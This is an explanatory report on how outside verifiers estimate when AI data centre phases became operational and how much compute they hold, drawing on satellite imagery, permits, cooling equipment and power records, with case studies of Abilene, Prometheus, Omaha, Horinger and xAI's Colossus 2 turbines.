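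Satellite images can also miss equipment that is indoors, as water-cooled chillers usually are, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. The researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, whose objection it also recounts, argued in 2024 that the number of chips, their type and their power consumption are hard to get from images. The Federation concedes that images can't show the chips, but argues that they are still a good independent check on construction. A verifier dating phases mainly needs the images for that check.

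Permits often date the end of construction accurately, but a building may not be operating by then. A Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation filing for Abilene's Building 3 gave a completion date of 21 March 2026. A satellite image from three days later showed a building that looked complete, but Oracle's statement the following month implied that it still wasn't operational. A single building may have one filing for its shell and another for the rooms inside, and the second is more useful. Epoch AI's date for Building 2, 24 December 2025, comes from a filing for four data halls and an office.

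The time between a building's exterior looking finished and the building becoming operational varies too much to estimate with a fixed delay. Epoch AI puts it at about two months for Buildings 3 and 4 at Abilene. In Wisconsin, the cooling equipment and generators of Microsoft's first building looked complete in September 2025, but the building became operational nearly seven months later. Interpretations of the same image can also change. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) captioned its Abilene image of 26 September 2025 as showing two buildings that were likely fully operational, but Epoch AI now reads that image as showing only one such building.

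None of these sources shows the day the chips start running. For each phase, a verifier can instead record the dates of the last evidence that it was not yet fully operational and the first evidence that it was. The true date should be between them.

### Stargate Abilene, building by building

| Building | Construction | Last evidence against full operation | First evidence for it | Epoch AI's estimate | Running total (IT power) |
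|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Clearing from May 2024; chillers in place by June 2025 | 28 June 2025 | 30 September 2025 | 26 September 2025 | 103 MW |
| 2 | Clearing from May 2024; trucks still present in September 2025 | 26 September 2025 | 9 March 2026 | 24 December 2025 | 206 MW |
| 3 and 4 | Looked complete on 24 March 2026 | 22 April 2026 | 10 September 2026 | 23 May 2026 | 412 MW |
| 5 and 6 | Building 6 still without chillers on 24 March 2026 | 28 July 2026 | 10 September 2026 | 10 September 2026 | 618 MW |
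| 7 and 8 | Roofed by 28 July 2026 | 10 September 2026 | None | 1 November 2026 | 824 MW |

The 9 March date comes from an Oracle post saying that two buildings were "completely operational". Tom's Hardware's *Oracle hits back at Stargate data center cancellation reports* (2026) reproduces the post. The range for Buildings 3 and 4 is nearly five months, though Oracle's June figure of 42% delivered suggests that Building 3 was ready by then. As of late 2026, Epoch AI's projection is still the only source for dating Buildings 7 and 8.

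The schedule slipped slightly. Data Center Dynamics' *Crusoe begins construction on second phase of Abilene, Texas data center campus* gave a date of mid-2026 for the six later buildings, but by March 2026 Crusoe was saying the end of 2026.

A catalogue's update dates can mislead too. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* (2026), the Abilene entry rose from 509,000 to 764,000 H100-equivalents on 28 October 2026, seven weeks after the Oracle statement that justified the change, and to 1,019,000 four days later. Someone comparing the catalogue on 27 October and 1 November would have seen the campus's listed computing capacity double, although Oracle had been installing chips for months.

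A building can also stop working after it opens. The Business Times' *Oracle and OpenAI end plans to expand flagship data centre* reported, citing unnamed sources, that winter weather in early 2026 had affected liquid-cooling machinery at Abilene and taken buildings offline for days. Such an outage hardly affects a count of installed chips, but it matters when estimating how much computing they performed.

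Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI began discussing the expansion in mid-2025, and crews started clearing the land that November. In March 2026, news came out that Oracle and OpenAI had dropped the plan, which some accounts shortened to "canceled". Tom's Hardware's *Oracle and OpenAI's Abilene expansion saga detailed* explains that the companies had dropped an expansion lease they had never finalised, and that the eight existing buildings were unaffected. Meta considered taking the land before Microsoft did.

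Crusoe now plans two buildings there with 336 MW of IT power each, and expects to energise the first in mid-2027. Epoch AI estimates that that building will be operational in September 2027. The images of cleared land were accurate, but a verifier who had recorded the new buildings as future OpenAI capacity would have named the wrong user.

Dates matter most when a verifier wants to know how much training a site could have done. Oracle said on its September call that OpenAI's newly released GPT-6 Astra was trained at Abilene, according to Constellation Research. If the training ran from 1 January to 31 August 2026 and used every operational chip at 40% utilisation, the campus could have performed about 6 × 10²⁷ operations. This estimate uses Epoch AI's dates, which put two buildings in operation for the first 142 days and four for the remaining 101. Assuming all eight buildings operated for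 the whole period would give 1.7 × 10²⁸, nearly three times as many.

### Meta's Prometheus

Prometheus, in New Albany, Ohio, is a much less regular campus. Cleanview says Meta opened five ordinary data centre buildings there between 2020 and 2023, before it began building new designs for AI. Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* (2026) appears to leave those five out, since the first building on its list opened in September 2025. The 27 buildings on the list are spread along the length of a business park. They include conventional halls, buildings that belong to the data centre landlords QTS and Vantage, and 18 weatherproof tents.

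| Buildings | Type | Operational | IT power added (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | Conventional halls, at least one owned by QTS | By January 2026 | 368 |
| 7–10 | Tents | By 31 August 2026 | 103 |
| 11–12 and 16–21 | Tents | Projected for November 2026 | 205 |
| 13–15 | Vantage halls | Projected for January to July 2027 | 192 |
| 22–27 | Tents | Projected for the third quarter of 2028 | 154 |

A finished exterior isn't enough to show that a tent is operating, because the tent may still lack power. By late August 2026, the twelve tents in the north of the campus looked complete, but no power plant was running to supply them. Six were waiting for a gas plant called Socrates North, where a drone flight on 19 August found no turbines running. The other six depend on a plant that isn't due until 2028.

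In the south, an infrared video from 31 August showed bright roof vents on four of six tents (67%). It also suggested that about 139 MW of the neighbouring gas plant's 200 MW of turbines (69%) was running, which agrees well with the tent count. The tents could have started running weeks before the video was taken.

A later copy of Epoch AI's directory lists Prometheus at 770,000 H100-equivalents, up from 536,000. The new total matches Epoch AI's earlier projection for 30 November, so it may be that projection, listed as current once its date arrived. A verifier should look for fresh evidence before treating it as an observation.

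### Plans that stop or change

Microsoft paused part of its Wisconsin project in January 2025. Data Center Dynamics' *Microsoft pauses construction on part of data center site in Mount Pleasant* quotes a company statement saying it was evaluating "scope and recent changes in technology". The first building went ahead. The pause covered two other pieces of land, of 115 and 791 acres, according to Construction Briefing's *Microsoft pauses construction of US$3b Wisconsin data centre*.

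Both are active again. Global Construction Review's *Microsoft green lights second phase of “world’s most powerful AI” data centre* reported that Microsoft committed another $4 billion later in 2025. Lockwood's *Mount Pleasant* links that money to a second Fairwater building on the 115 acres, due in 2027. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* (2026) found that the building's shell was almost complete in May 2026. In the larger area, crews had replaced the groundwork for the original design with groundwork for nine different buildings.

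In early 2025, a verifier would have been wrong either to count the paused phase as capacity or to treat it as abandoned. Epoch AI projects 2,263 MW of IT power for the whole site by May 2028, but only 369 MW was operational in mid-2026. Two thirds of the projected total is for nine buildings whose sites were still bare ground in May 2026.

Fermi America claimed on its website to have finished a first stage of construction at Project Matador in Texas. Cleanview found no data centre building above ground, and saw no progress when it compared images from one month to the next. Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants* attributes this to Fermi having no tenant, without which it couldn't raise the funds to build. In a table of phases, Matador's data centre buildings would have no operational capacity and no projected date, despite Fermi's claim.

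A signed tenant is better evidence than a press release that a project will finish on time, but it is still not very reliable. For American data centres with their own power plants, Cleanview expects about 3 gigawatts of capacity by the end of 2026. By the end of 2027, the total could reach 13 gigawatts if every project with a signed tenant finishes on time, or only 5 gigawatts if delays are common.

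Forecasts based on images and permits also tend to be too early. In November 2025, Epoch AI expected facility power to pass 1 gigawatt at Prometheus in May 2026 and at Abilene in July 2026. It now estimates that Abilene passed that level in November 2026 and that Prometheus will do so in 2027. Its forecast for Microsoft's first Wisconsin building was off by only a few weeks, probably because the building looked nearly finished when the forecast was made.

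### Newer phases hold newer chips

After dating the phases, it is tempting to work out one ratio of chips to megawatts and apply it to the whole site. Google's Omaha campus shows why this fails. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (2026) gives each of five buildings 79 MW of IT power, but the later ones get much faster chips:

| Building | Operational | IT power (MW) | H100-equivalents added | H100-equivalents per MW |
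|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 2024 | 79 | 40,000 | 510 |
| 2 | November 2024 | 79 | 48,000 | 610 |
| 3 | June 2026 (estimate) | 79 | 111,000 | 1,400 |
| 4 | January 2028 (projection) | 79 | 304,000 | 3,800 |
| 5 | July 2028 (projection) | 79 | 401,000 | 5,100 |

The campus now has 237 MW and 199,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI projects that it will have 395 MW and 904,000 H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2028, which is 1.7 times the power and 4.5 times the computing rate. Applying today's average of 840 H100-equivalents per megawatt to the finished campus would give about 332,000, little more than a third of the projection. Applying the fifth building's ratio to all five buildings would give about 2 million, more than twice the projection.

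The evidence for the last two rows is much weaker than for the first three. In May 2026 the land for Buildings 4 and 5 was still empty, and Epoch AI dated Building 4 by assuming that its foundation would start that month and that construction would take as long as Building 3's. The speed of the chips is also a projection. But computing per megawatt had already grown by Building 3, which gets about 2.8 times as much from each megawatt as Building 1. If Google later puts new chips into Building 1, its row will need a second date and a new ratio.

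## Estimating installed chips from imagery, permits and company statements

Nobody outside the companies has counted the chips at Abilene, Prometheus or Omaha. Epoch AI usually estimates the number by working out how much IT power a building has, often from the cooling equipment outside, and then how many chips that power could run. If a company has published a chip count, Epoch AI can work out the power from that instead. It trusts this method more but can seldom use it.

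### From cooling equipment to IT power

Nearly all the electricity a server uses turns into heat, so a building needs cooling capacity at least equal to its IT power. The analyst first identifies the type of cooling equipment. An air-cooled chiller is a long box with a refrigeration circuit inside and many small fans on top, which draw outdoor air over hot coils. A cooling tower removes heat by evaporating water, and it has fewer, much larger fans. Epoch AI recognised the units beside the buildings at Abilene as air-cooled chillers because each has 24 fans.

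Epoch AI collected manufacturers' specifications for hundreds of cooling products and looked for features that predict how much heat a unit can remove. For air-cooled chillers, it uses the number of fans. Cooling towers have a separate model, and fan diameter and the floor space of the unit also help to predict capacity. The next step is:

IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

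The cooling overhead accounts for power supplies and lights, which also give off heat inside the building. Total cooling capacity should therefore be between IT power and facility power, which puts the overhead between 1 and the peak PUE. For example, if an image shows 80 chillers and the model gives 1.5 MW for each, total cooling capacity is 120 MW. With an overhead of 1.15, that would support about 104 MW of IT power.

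Multiplying IT power by peak PUE gives facility power. Unless it has better evidence for a site, Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for companies that run very large data centres, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else. The figures behind these defaults are mostly averages over time. Google averaged 1.09 in 2025, the research firm SemiAnalysis has used 1.35 for a typical data centre with several tenants, and the Uptime Institute reports an average of 1.44 for data centres of 30 MW or more. Peak PUE should be higher than the average, so 1.4 looks slightly low compared with Uptime's figure, unless new AI sites are more efficient than those Uptime surveyed.

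Analysts can also estimate facility power from permits. American data centres normally need an air quality permit for their diesel backup generators, and the application gives the number of generators and the capacity of each. If the generators can power the whole building, their combined capacity is roughly its peak power. Fifty generators of 3 MW each would suggest 150 MW of facility power, or 107 MW of IT power at a peak PUE of 1.4.

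The Federation of American Scientists suggests that images of a data hall taken before the roof goes on could show how many rows of racks it will have. A building with 50,000 B200s would need about 700 racks of 72 chips each, so even a rough count of the rows could expose a badly wrong estimate of the chip count.

### From IT power to chips

The second stage divides IT power by the power needed for each chip:

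chips = IT power ÷ (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

Chip power is the maker's rated maximum for the chip alone, about 1.2 kW for a B200 in Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 server. The server overhead accounts for the server's ordinary processors, memory and networking parts. The IT overhead accounts for IT equipment outside the AI servers, and Epoch AI sets it at 1.14 for every type of chip, based on expert advice and Nvidia's reference design. For the GB200 NVL72, multiplying the two overheads gives 1.74, so the server overhead is about 1.53. Each B200 therefore needs about 2.1 kW of IT power.

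Epoch AI calculates the server overhead for Nvidia chips from data sheets. For other companies' servers, including Google's and Huawei's, it uses the combined ratio of 1.74, which comes from an Nvidia product. If a Huawei server uses a larger share of its power for networking than that product does, the formula will overestimate the number of chips.

These estimates require knowing which chip is in the building, and companies often don't say. Epoch AI keeps a separate dataset of which companies own which chips, and assumes that chips go into service one quarter after they are sold. For a Google data centre that opened in the first quarter of 2026, it assumes a mix of two generations of Google's own chips, the TPU v6e and TPU v7. For a Microsoft site operating by the second quarter of 2025, it assumes B200s. The lag seems reasonable for Abilene, where Building 1 took about three months to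 go from first racks to full operation. But a building that opens late could contain the chips its owner bought for the original date.

The ownership data also depends partly on the data centre estimates. Epoch AI estimated how many chips xAI owns, and some of Amazon's chips, by analysing the companies' data centres. It says it uses only the independent parts of the ownership data when estimating a site. Even so, agreement between the two datasets on xAI doesn't confirm either one, because they would agree even if both were wrong.

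### One building at Abilene

Starting from the 147 MW of facility power that Epoch AI settled on for each building, and using its default peak PUE, the calculation is:

147 MW ÷ 1.4 = 105 MW of IT power

105,000 kW ÷ (1.2 kW × 1.74) = about 50,300 chips

50,300 × (5 × 10¹⁵) ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵) = about 127,000 H100-equivalents

In the last line, 5 × 10¹⁵ is the approximate number of 8-bit operations a B200 can perform per second. Changing one assumption at a time, including facility power to either end of Epoch AI's range, shows which of them matter:

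| Assumption changed | IT power (MW) | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 105 | 50,300 | 127,000 |
| Facility power of 139 MW | 99 | 47,600 | 120,000 |
| Facility power of 190 MW | 136 | 65,000 | 164,000 |
| Peak PUE of 1.2 | 123 | 58,700 | 148,000 |
| H100s instead of B200s | 105 | 72,200 | 72,200 |

The last row uses Nvidia's rating of 10.2 kW for a server with eight H100s. Mistaking the chips for the previous generation would raise the estimated chip count by 44% but lower the estimated computing rate by 43%. No value in the range of power estimates would cause as large an error in the computing rate.

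An earlier version of Epoch AI's entry listed 421 MW for four buildings, or about 105 MW each, the figure used in the calculation above. Epoch AI now uses 103 MW per building, to match the figures from Crusoe and Oracle. This lowers the estimate to about 49,300 chips per building, just under the 50,000 that Crusoe planned for.

The calculation can also start from Crusoe's chip count. Multiplying 50,000 chips by 1.2 kW each and then by 1.74 gives 104 MW, within about 1% of the companies' power figure. This is good evidence that the published chip count and power describe the same design, but much weaker evidence that an outsider could have found the number of chips without help. Some of Epoch AI's six estimates came from reported power, and its chip model needs a chip count, which for Abilene had to come from a company. The six estimates range from 5% below the chosen value to 29% above it,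 which is probably a better guide to how far off an outsider could be.

The type of chip in the later buildings is also somewhat uncertain, since Epoch AI lists both B200s and B300s at Abilene. If a building had chips that drew 1.4 kW each, the same 105 MW would run only about 43,000 of them.

### How accurate the estimates are

The best published check on the cooling model comes from Google's Omaha campus. Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers at one building, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and its model estimated their total cooling capacity at 210.5 MW. A permit document lists the towers' capacity as 144,480 gallons of water per minute. The industry's standard conversion is 4,396 watts of cooling for every three gallons per minute, which puts the permit figure at 211.7 MW, less than 1% above the model's estimate.

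However, this only confirms the cooling capacity. Dividing 210.5 MW by an overhead between 1 and 1.2 would give 175 to 210 MW of IT power, but Epoch AI lists each Omaha building at 79 MW. Epoch AI must have had some other reason to put the IT power so much lower. Google may have installed spare towers, or sized them for hotter days or future equipment. A verifier who measured the towers almost perfectly and then applied the formula would still have estimated more than twice as much IT power as Epoch AI did, and so more than twice as many chips.

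Omaha is one of very few such checks. Epoch AI has obtained a true cooling capacity in only two cases, and its estimates were nearly perfect in both. In other cases, it compared the cooling model's results with reference values such as IT power calculated from a chip count, and the results were 77% to 118% of those values. Many of the reference values are themselves estimates, so the comparison partly measures how well two methods agree.

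The 77–118% range also makes the model look somewhat more accurate than it is likely to be on new sites. The largest error was originally higher, and Epoch AI then tuned the model, partly on the same reference data. Models usually do worse on sites they were not tuned to fit. A fairer test would leave some sites out of the tuning and then check the model on them.

Epoch AI says 80% of its IT power estimates are accurate to within a factor of 1.4. For one Abilene building, that means anywhere from about 36,000 to 70,000 B200s, and one estimate in five would be further off. Even larger errors are possible according to manufacturers' specifications, because a cooling unit's real capacity can be half or twice what the model predicts, depending on the operating conditions its owner chooses. Epoch AI has not seen errors that large in practice.

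The Federation of American Scientists gives another comparison, for xAI's first Colossus data centre in Memphis, where Epoch AI's calculations ranged from about 200 to 500 MW and the published expected capacity was 300 MW. The Federation calls this "in line". The published figure does fall within the range, but the top of the range is two and a half times the bottom. The Federation's report isn't fully independent either, because its author had worked on Epoch AI's satellite analysis.

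Adding up the estimates for several buildings doesn't necessarily reduce the percentage error. If the model overestimates one type of chiller by 20%, it will overestimate all eight Abilene buildings by 20%, because they use the same design. Errors are more likely to cancel out across a whole catalogue, with many owners and kinds of equipment, than across one large campus.

The factor of 1.4 covers only the error in power, and misidentifying the chip type can add a larger error. At Omaha, a verifier who knew the exact power but assumed the wrong generation of Google chip could be wrong by nearly a factor of three.

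### How the method goes wrong

The largest error Epoch AI reports came from misidentifying cooling equipment. Epoch applied its cooling-tower model to Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin and got 1.5 GW, about four times the 369 MW it later listed as operational there. The units were air-cooled condensers, which can look like cooling towers from above but don't evaporate water, so a fan of the same size removes much less heat. The building's size revealed the error, since it was far too small for 1.5 GW. Dividing an estimate by the building's floor area and comparing the result with similar sites would catch most mistakes of this size.

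Amazon's standard buildings cause the opposite error. They have no obvious fans outside, so the cooling model doesn't work for them, and an analyst who relied on it alone would miss the tens of thousands of Trainium chips (Amazon's own accelerators) that one building can contain. If a building has no visible cooling but has a substation and long rows of generators beside it, analysts have reason to look for other evidence. Epoch AI expects this design to become rarer as chips are packed more densely.

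Estimates based on backup generators can make a site look smaller than it is. Operators often install enough generators to carry the whole load, but some install far fewer, which Epoch AI finds increasingly common at the largest AI data centres. If the generators cover only half the load, a chip estimate based on them will be half what it should be. A generator total well below the figure from the cooling equipment or substation suggests that the generators cover only part of the load.

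Builders install cooling months before the chips run, and idle chillers look the same as working ones in imagery. Epoch AI's image of Abilene from 15 January 2026 shows what appears to be all the cooling equipment at Building 3 and about 80% of the chillers at Building 4. Counting chillers that day would have given about 390 MW of IT power, when only the 206 MW of the first two buildings was operational. Other details in the images hinted that Buildings 3 and 4 were unfinished, such as construction work in January and fewer parked cars in March than at the finished buildings.

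An analyst can also estimate the right amount of power but assign AI chips to the wrong building. Epoch AI once included five older Meta data centres in its Prometheus entry, believing Meta had refitted them with 129,000 H100s. In April 2026, an industry expert told Epoch AI that those weren't the refitted buildings, and that the first tent on the site wasn't for AI. Epoch AI then lowered the planned total from 1.2 million to 1.0 million H100-equivalents. The 129,000 H100s are presumably elsewhere. Images could not have shown whether the buildings held AI chips, since ordinary servers need power and cooling too.

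### Huawei's Horinger campus

Horinger, near Hohhot in Inner Mongolia, is harder to assess than Abilene because its owner makes its own chips and there are fewer public records to check. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that the campus had 170 MW of IT power and 81,000 H100-equivalents as of August 2026.

| Building | Operational | IT power added (MW) | H100-equivalents added |
|---|---|---|---|
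| 1 | June 2025 | 42 | 19,000 |
| 4 | May 2026 | 45 | 22,000 |
| 5 | August 2026 | 83 | 40,000 |
| 2 | December 2026 (estimate) | 46 | 23,000 |
| 6 | February 2028 (estimate) | 135 | 37,000 |

Epoch AI leaves out the whole northern zone of Huawei's Horinger campus, because the cooling there is too weak for AI work. The evidence that the other buildings contain AI chips comes partly from Huawei. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, cite company documents that describe "hypernode" servers, which are mainly for training and running large models. They also think the campus serves various other users and applications.

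Because no earnings calls covered individual buildings, Epoch AI looked for signs that the cooling was running. Some fans had coloured smears, which can appear when a satellite records each colour at a slightly different moment and the blades move in between. It also looked for water vapour above the cooling towers. In March 2026 Building 4 had its towers but no visible vapour, and a crane still stood over it, so Epoch AI didn't count it until an image in May showed the fans turning. Moving fans and vapour are better evidence of operation than a finished exterior. But as the Federation of American Scientists points out, images don't show how fast fans are running, so they can't show whether the halls are full.

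Epoch AI assumes that about 76% of the racks are in use, the reported rate for the Horinger New Area, the wider district that includes the campus. Cottier and Bye's figure of 286 MW appears to be the capacity before this reduction, since 76% of it is 217 MW, almost exactly the 216 MW that Epoch AI projects for the first four buildings. The district average may be a poor guide to how full Huawei's own halls are. The three working buildings would have about 224 MW and 107,000 H100-equivalents if full, or about 112 MW and 53,000 if half full.

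Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* reports two cross-checks on the power estimate, a 304 MW substation and 230 MW of backup generators. Both are the right order of magnitude, but they are weak checks. The generators fall short of 286 MW, but they may not cover the whole load. If 304 MW is the substation's full rating, it could supply 286 MW of IT equipment only if cooling and everything else added no more than 6%. That rating fits the reduced figure of 216 MW much better.

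According to Xataka, the estimate corresponds to about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. An Ascend 910C counts as roughly 0.76 of an H100, which matches the occupancy rate only by coincidence. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, a system of 384 Ascend 910Cs and their network switches, provides a check on the power per chip. heise online's *Huawei competes against Nvidia with many chips* gives its reported consumption as around 560 kW, or 1.46 kW per chip. At that rate, 170 MW would run about 117,000 chips, 3% more than Xataka's total of 113,000. So the borrowed overhead of 1.74 probably hasn't distorted the Horinger estimate much. The check doesn't test the occupancy rate, because it starts from the same 170 MW.

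A verifier who applied Abilene's ratio to Horinger would have credited Huawei with 210,000 H100-equivalents instead of 81,000, because Abilene has about 1,240 per megawatt of IT power and Horinger about 480. Newer chips don't necessarily raise the ratio. For Building 6, Epoch AI starts from a reported capacity of 100,000 chips, assumes that Huawei will install its newer Ascend 950DT, and applies the same 76%. The result is about 270 H100-equivalents per megawatt, well below the ratio for the older buildings, which is the reverse of the pattern at Omaha.

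Chinese public records help a little. A local government notice said that Building 2 completed an acceptance filing around 23 September 2026, and Epoch AI added three months to that date for installing the servers.

The evidence is thinner for another campus in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) estimates that site at 221 MW and 123,000 H100-equivalents, using satellite images and knowledge of chip supply and efficiency, but no regulatory filings. It describes the chips as "possibly" owned by ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. Epoch AI often infers the type of chip from the owner, so uncertainty about the owner can make the chip type uncertain too. It assumes Ascend 910Cs at Ulanqab but estimates about 17% more computing power per megawatt there than at Horinger, so it evidently assumes different power needs per chip at the two sites.

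### Sites missing from the catalogue

Even perfect estimates for every site in Epoch AI's catalogue would leave out much of the world's computing power. Epoch AI's 90% interval for its coverage puts the missing share between 22% and 70%. The interval is wide partly because coverage is a ratio of two estimates. Epoch AI divides the total capacity of the sites in its catalogue by a world total based on its chip sales data.

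Coverage also rises slowly. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put it at 44% across 86 sites in September and 45% across 96 sites in November. The world total grew in the meantime, and sites added later tend to be smaller. Most of the catalogue is in the United States. Epoch AI thinks that data centres below 100 MW could together account for a significant amount of computing.

Satellites become much less useful below about 10 MW, or roughly 10,000 H100s. Koopmanschap and Barten attribute this to cooling equipment. A site of 10,000 H100s fits into about 2,000 square metres but needs cooling towers or large chillers, and only 3% of US commercial buildings up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. A site of 1,000 H100s can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or supermarket. A site of 100 fits into a 12-metre container, with outdoor units like those on 43% of US commercial buildings.

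The 10 MW figure comes from a single analysis, Joshua Clymer's 2025 test of a satellite image classifier. The classifier found every data centre above 10 MW and missed all four below it, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. The sample included no data centres between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the real limit could be anywhere in that range. Four misses are also too few to show that small sites cannot be detected, because a method that finds half of them would still miss all four one time in sixteen. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the number rests on one study and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

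The limit depends on heat, so more computing power can fit under it as chips improve. Ten megawatts of IT power supports about 12,000 H100-equivalents at Abilene's ratio of computing power to IT power, and would support about 51,000 at the ratio Epoch AI projects for the fifth building at Omaha.

These figures also assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten think that deliberately hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents can't be ruled out. They use sales and ownership records to set a rough upper limit on the number of hidden chips. Epoch AI had matched 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips in its data to the companies that owned them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work would trace many of the other 4.5 million but still leave around a million unaccounted for, two and a half times as many as Abilene was designed to hold.

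## Assigning shared power to the right buildings

Most of these chip estimates start from the power of a single building. But the available records often cover a whole campus, a substation or a power plant that serves two data centres, so a verifier has to work out how much of the power went to that building.

### Seven figures for a site's power

A news report could call any of these figures a site's power. The last column gives the usual error if a verifier treats the figure as the maximum power the operating buildings can draw.

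| Figure | Who holds the record | Usual error |
|---|---|---|
| Requested grid connection | Utility and grid operator | Far too high, because it covers future phases and sometimes duplicate applications |
| Contracted capacity | Utility and customer | Too high until the last phase is full |
| Substation rating | Utility or site developer | Too high, because it includes spare capacity and sometimes other customers |
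| Permitted generation | Air quality regulator | Too high if some units are spare or unbuilt, too low if others run without a permit |
| Backup generation | Air quality regulator | Too low if the generators cover only part of the load |
| Metered peak | Utility, or the plant's owner for on-site generation | Usually a little low, but wrong in either direction if the meter misses a supply or includes another user |
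| Average draw | Utility and site operator | Too low |

Only the metered peak and the average draw measure a site's actual electricity use. Neither can be calculated from the other alone, so a verifier with only an annual electricity bill would need other evidence of how steady the load was to estimate the peak.

### The power balance of one site

facility power = grid import + on-site generation − exports − battery charging − other users' load

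If the batteries are supplying power instead of taking it, their output is added. Suppose a campus draws 180 MW from the grid while its own turbines generate 120 MW. Its batteries are taking 10 MW, another tenant is using 60 MW, and nothing goes back to the grid. At an assumed PUE of 1.3:

180 + 120 − 10 − 60 = 230 MW of facility power

230 ÷ 1.3 = 177 MW of IT power

Without the tenant's meter, the verifier would calculate 290 MW of facility power and 223 MW of IT power. The extra 46 MW is enough to power about 22,000 B200s, more than were needed to reach the cluster limit in Executive Order 14110 at 8-bit precision.

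| Mistake | Facility power (MW) | IT power (MW) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 230 | 177 | None |
| No meter for the tenant | 290 | 223 | 26% too high |
| No meter for the turbines | 110 | 85 | 52% too low |
| Grid meter only | 180 | 138 | 22% too low |
| Battery charging recorded as discharging | 250 | 192 | 9% too high |

Using the grid meter alone happens to give a more accurate answer than leaving out only the turbines, because the errors from omitting the turbines and the tenant partly cancel out. This shortcut would be less accurate at a campus with a smaller tenant.

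The tenant's meter also understates the tenant's power use if it covers only the servers and shared chillers cool the whole campus. At a PUE of 1.3, 60 MW of servers needs 78 MW of facility power. The operator's own share is then 212 MW, or 163 MW of IT power. Subtracting only the metered 60 MW overstates that share by 9%.

All the readings have to be from the same moment. If the campus imported 250 MW on a day when its turbines were down for repairs, adding that peak to the turbines' usual 120 MW would give 370 MW, which the campus never used.

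### Colossus 2 and its power plant in another state

xAI, the AI company that SpaceX acquired in early 2026, has a data centre called Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee. The gas turbines that supply it are just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, on land that belongs to an xAI subsidiary called MZX Tech. A verifier who searched only Tennessee's air permits would miss them.

The civil rights organisation NAACP is suing xAI over the turbines. Its *Complaint* (2026) reproduces aerial images, as well as emails in which xAI's consultant told the state regulator what was on site. E&E News' *xAI gets air permit for unauthorized gas turbines* describes the later permit. Our Tupelo's *xAI now has 46 gas turbines without air permits* and Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* (2026) give more recent turbine counts.

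| Date | Turbines at Southaven | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 18 August 2025 | 3 on site | Consultant's email |
| 31 October 2025 | 18 on site, at least 9 running | Aerial photograph and thermal image |
| 3 January 2026 | At least 27 on site | Aerial images |
| March 2026 | 41 permitted, roughly 20 already running | State permit and press report |
| May 2026 | 46 on site | State regulator |
| July 2026 | 59 on site | Press report |

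For most of this period, the permits contained almost no information about how much power the plant could generate. Mississippi classed the turbines as "mobile" because they sat on flatbed trailers, and let xAI run them for up to a year without an air permit. In February 2026, a verifier relying on permits would have recorded no generation, although the NAACP puts the capacity of the 27 turbines at 495 MW or more. A month later, the verifier would have recorded 1,200 MW, the capacity of the 41 turbines in the new permit, whether or not xAI had installed them.

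Counts by outsiders were also out of date. Clubic's *Le data center xAI d'Elon Musk fonctionnerait avec près de 50 turbines* (2026) reports that xAI added 19 turbines between 25 March and 2 May 2026, and that Mississippi didn't require it to declare them in advance. The NAACP believed there were 33 turbines on site when it asked for an injunction that month, but the regulator then confirmed 46.

On 30 October 2026, a federal judge refused to dismiss the case and found that the turbines were not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's air quality plan. The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive* (2026) notes that the complaint's figures for turbines and megawatts are still allegations. xAI had said in August that it would replace the unpermitted units with a larger permitted plant, which could take at least a year. During the changeover, a verifier who added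 the permitted capacity to the trailers' capacity would count some of the same supply twice.

### How many turbines were running

In the thermal image from 31 October 2025, at least nine of the 18 turbines were hot, so they were probably running. Five were SMT-130s and four were larger TM2500s. At the ratings in the complaint, those nine could generate 153 to 165 MW. The consultant had put the combined output of all 18 at 400.5 MW, so counting every turbine on site would have more than doubled the estimate for that moment.

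Five days later, the consultant wrote that all the SMT-130s and TM2500s were "operating". More of them may have started by then, or the consultant may have meant only that they were ready for use. A thermal image also doesn't show how much power each turbine is producing, because a turbine at half power is still hot.

Even the total rating is uncertain. The complaint's figures for each model add up to at most 366 MW for the same 18 turbines, about 9% below the consultant's total. Gas turbines produce less power in hot weather, so the manufacturer's rating can differ from the rating at the site. A verifier needs to know which one a document uses.

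Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'* includes a second set of thermal images, taken by drone in late January 2026. The images showed more than a dozen unpermitted turbines running, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *Unpermitted Turbines Fueling AI Data Centers and Polluting Communities*. That fits the consultant's statement in December that nine newly delivered turbines would not run until they had pollution controls.

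xAI's first Memphis data centre, Colossus 1, had a similar gap between its permits and its turbines. The Southern Environmental Law Center, which represents the NAACP, alleged that xAI had installed at least 35 turbines there without permits, and its thermal images showed most of them running. BOOM's *Elon Musk’s xAI Sued For Operating Gas Turbines Without Permits* reports that, despite claims that half were being removed, a flight on 15 June 2025 found 26 still on site. Three of the 26 were new, and total power output was nearly unchanged. The county permitted 15 turbines the following month.

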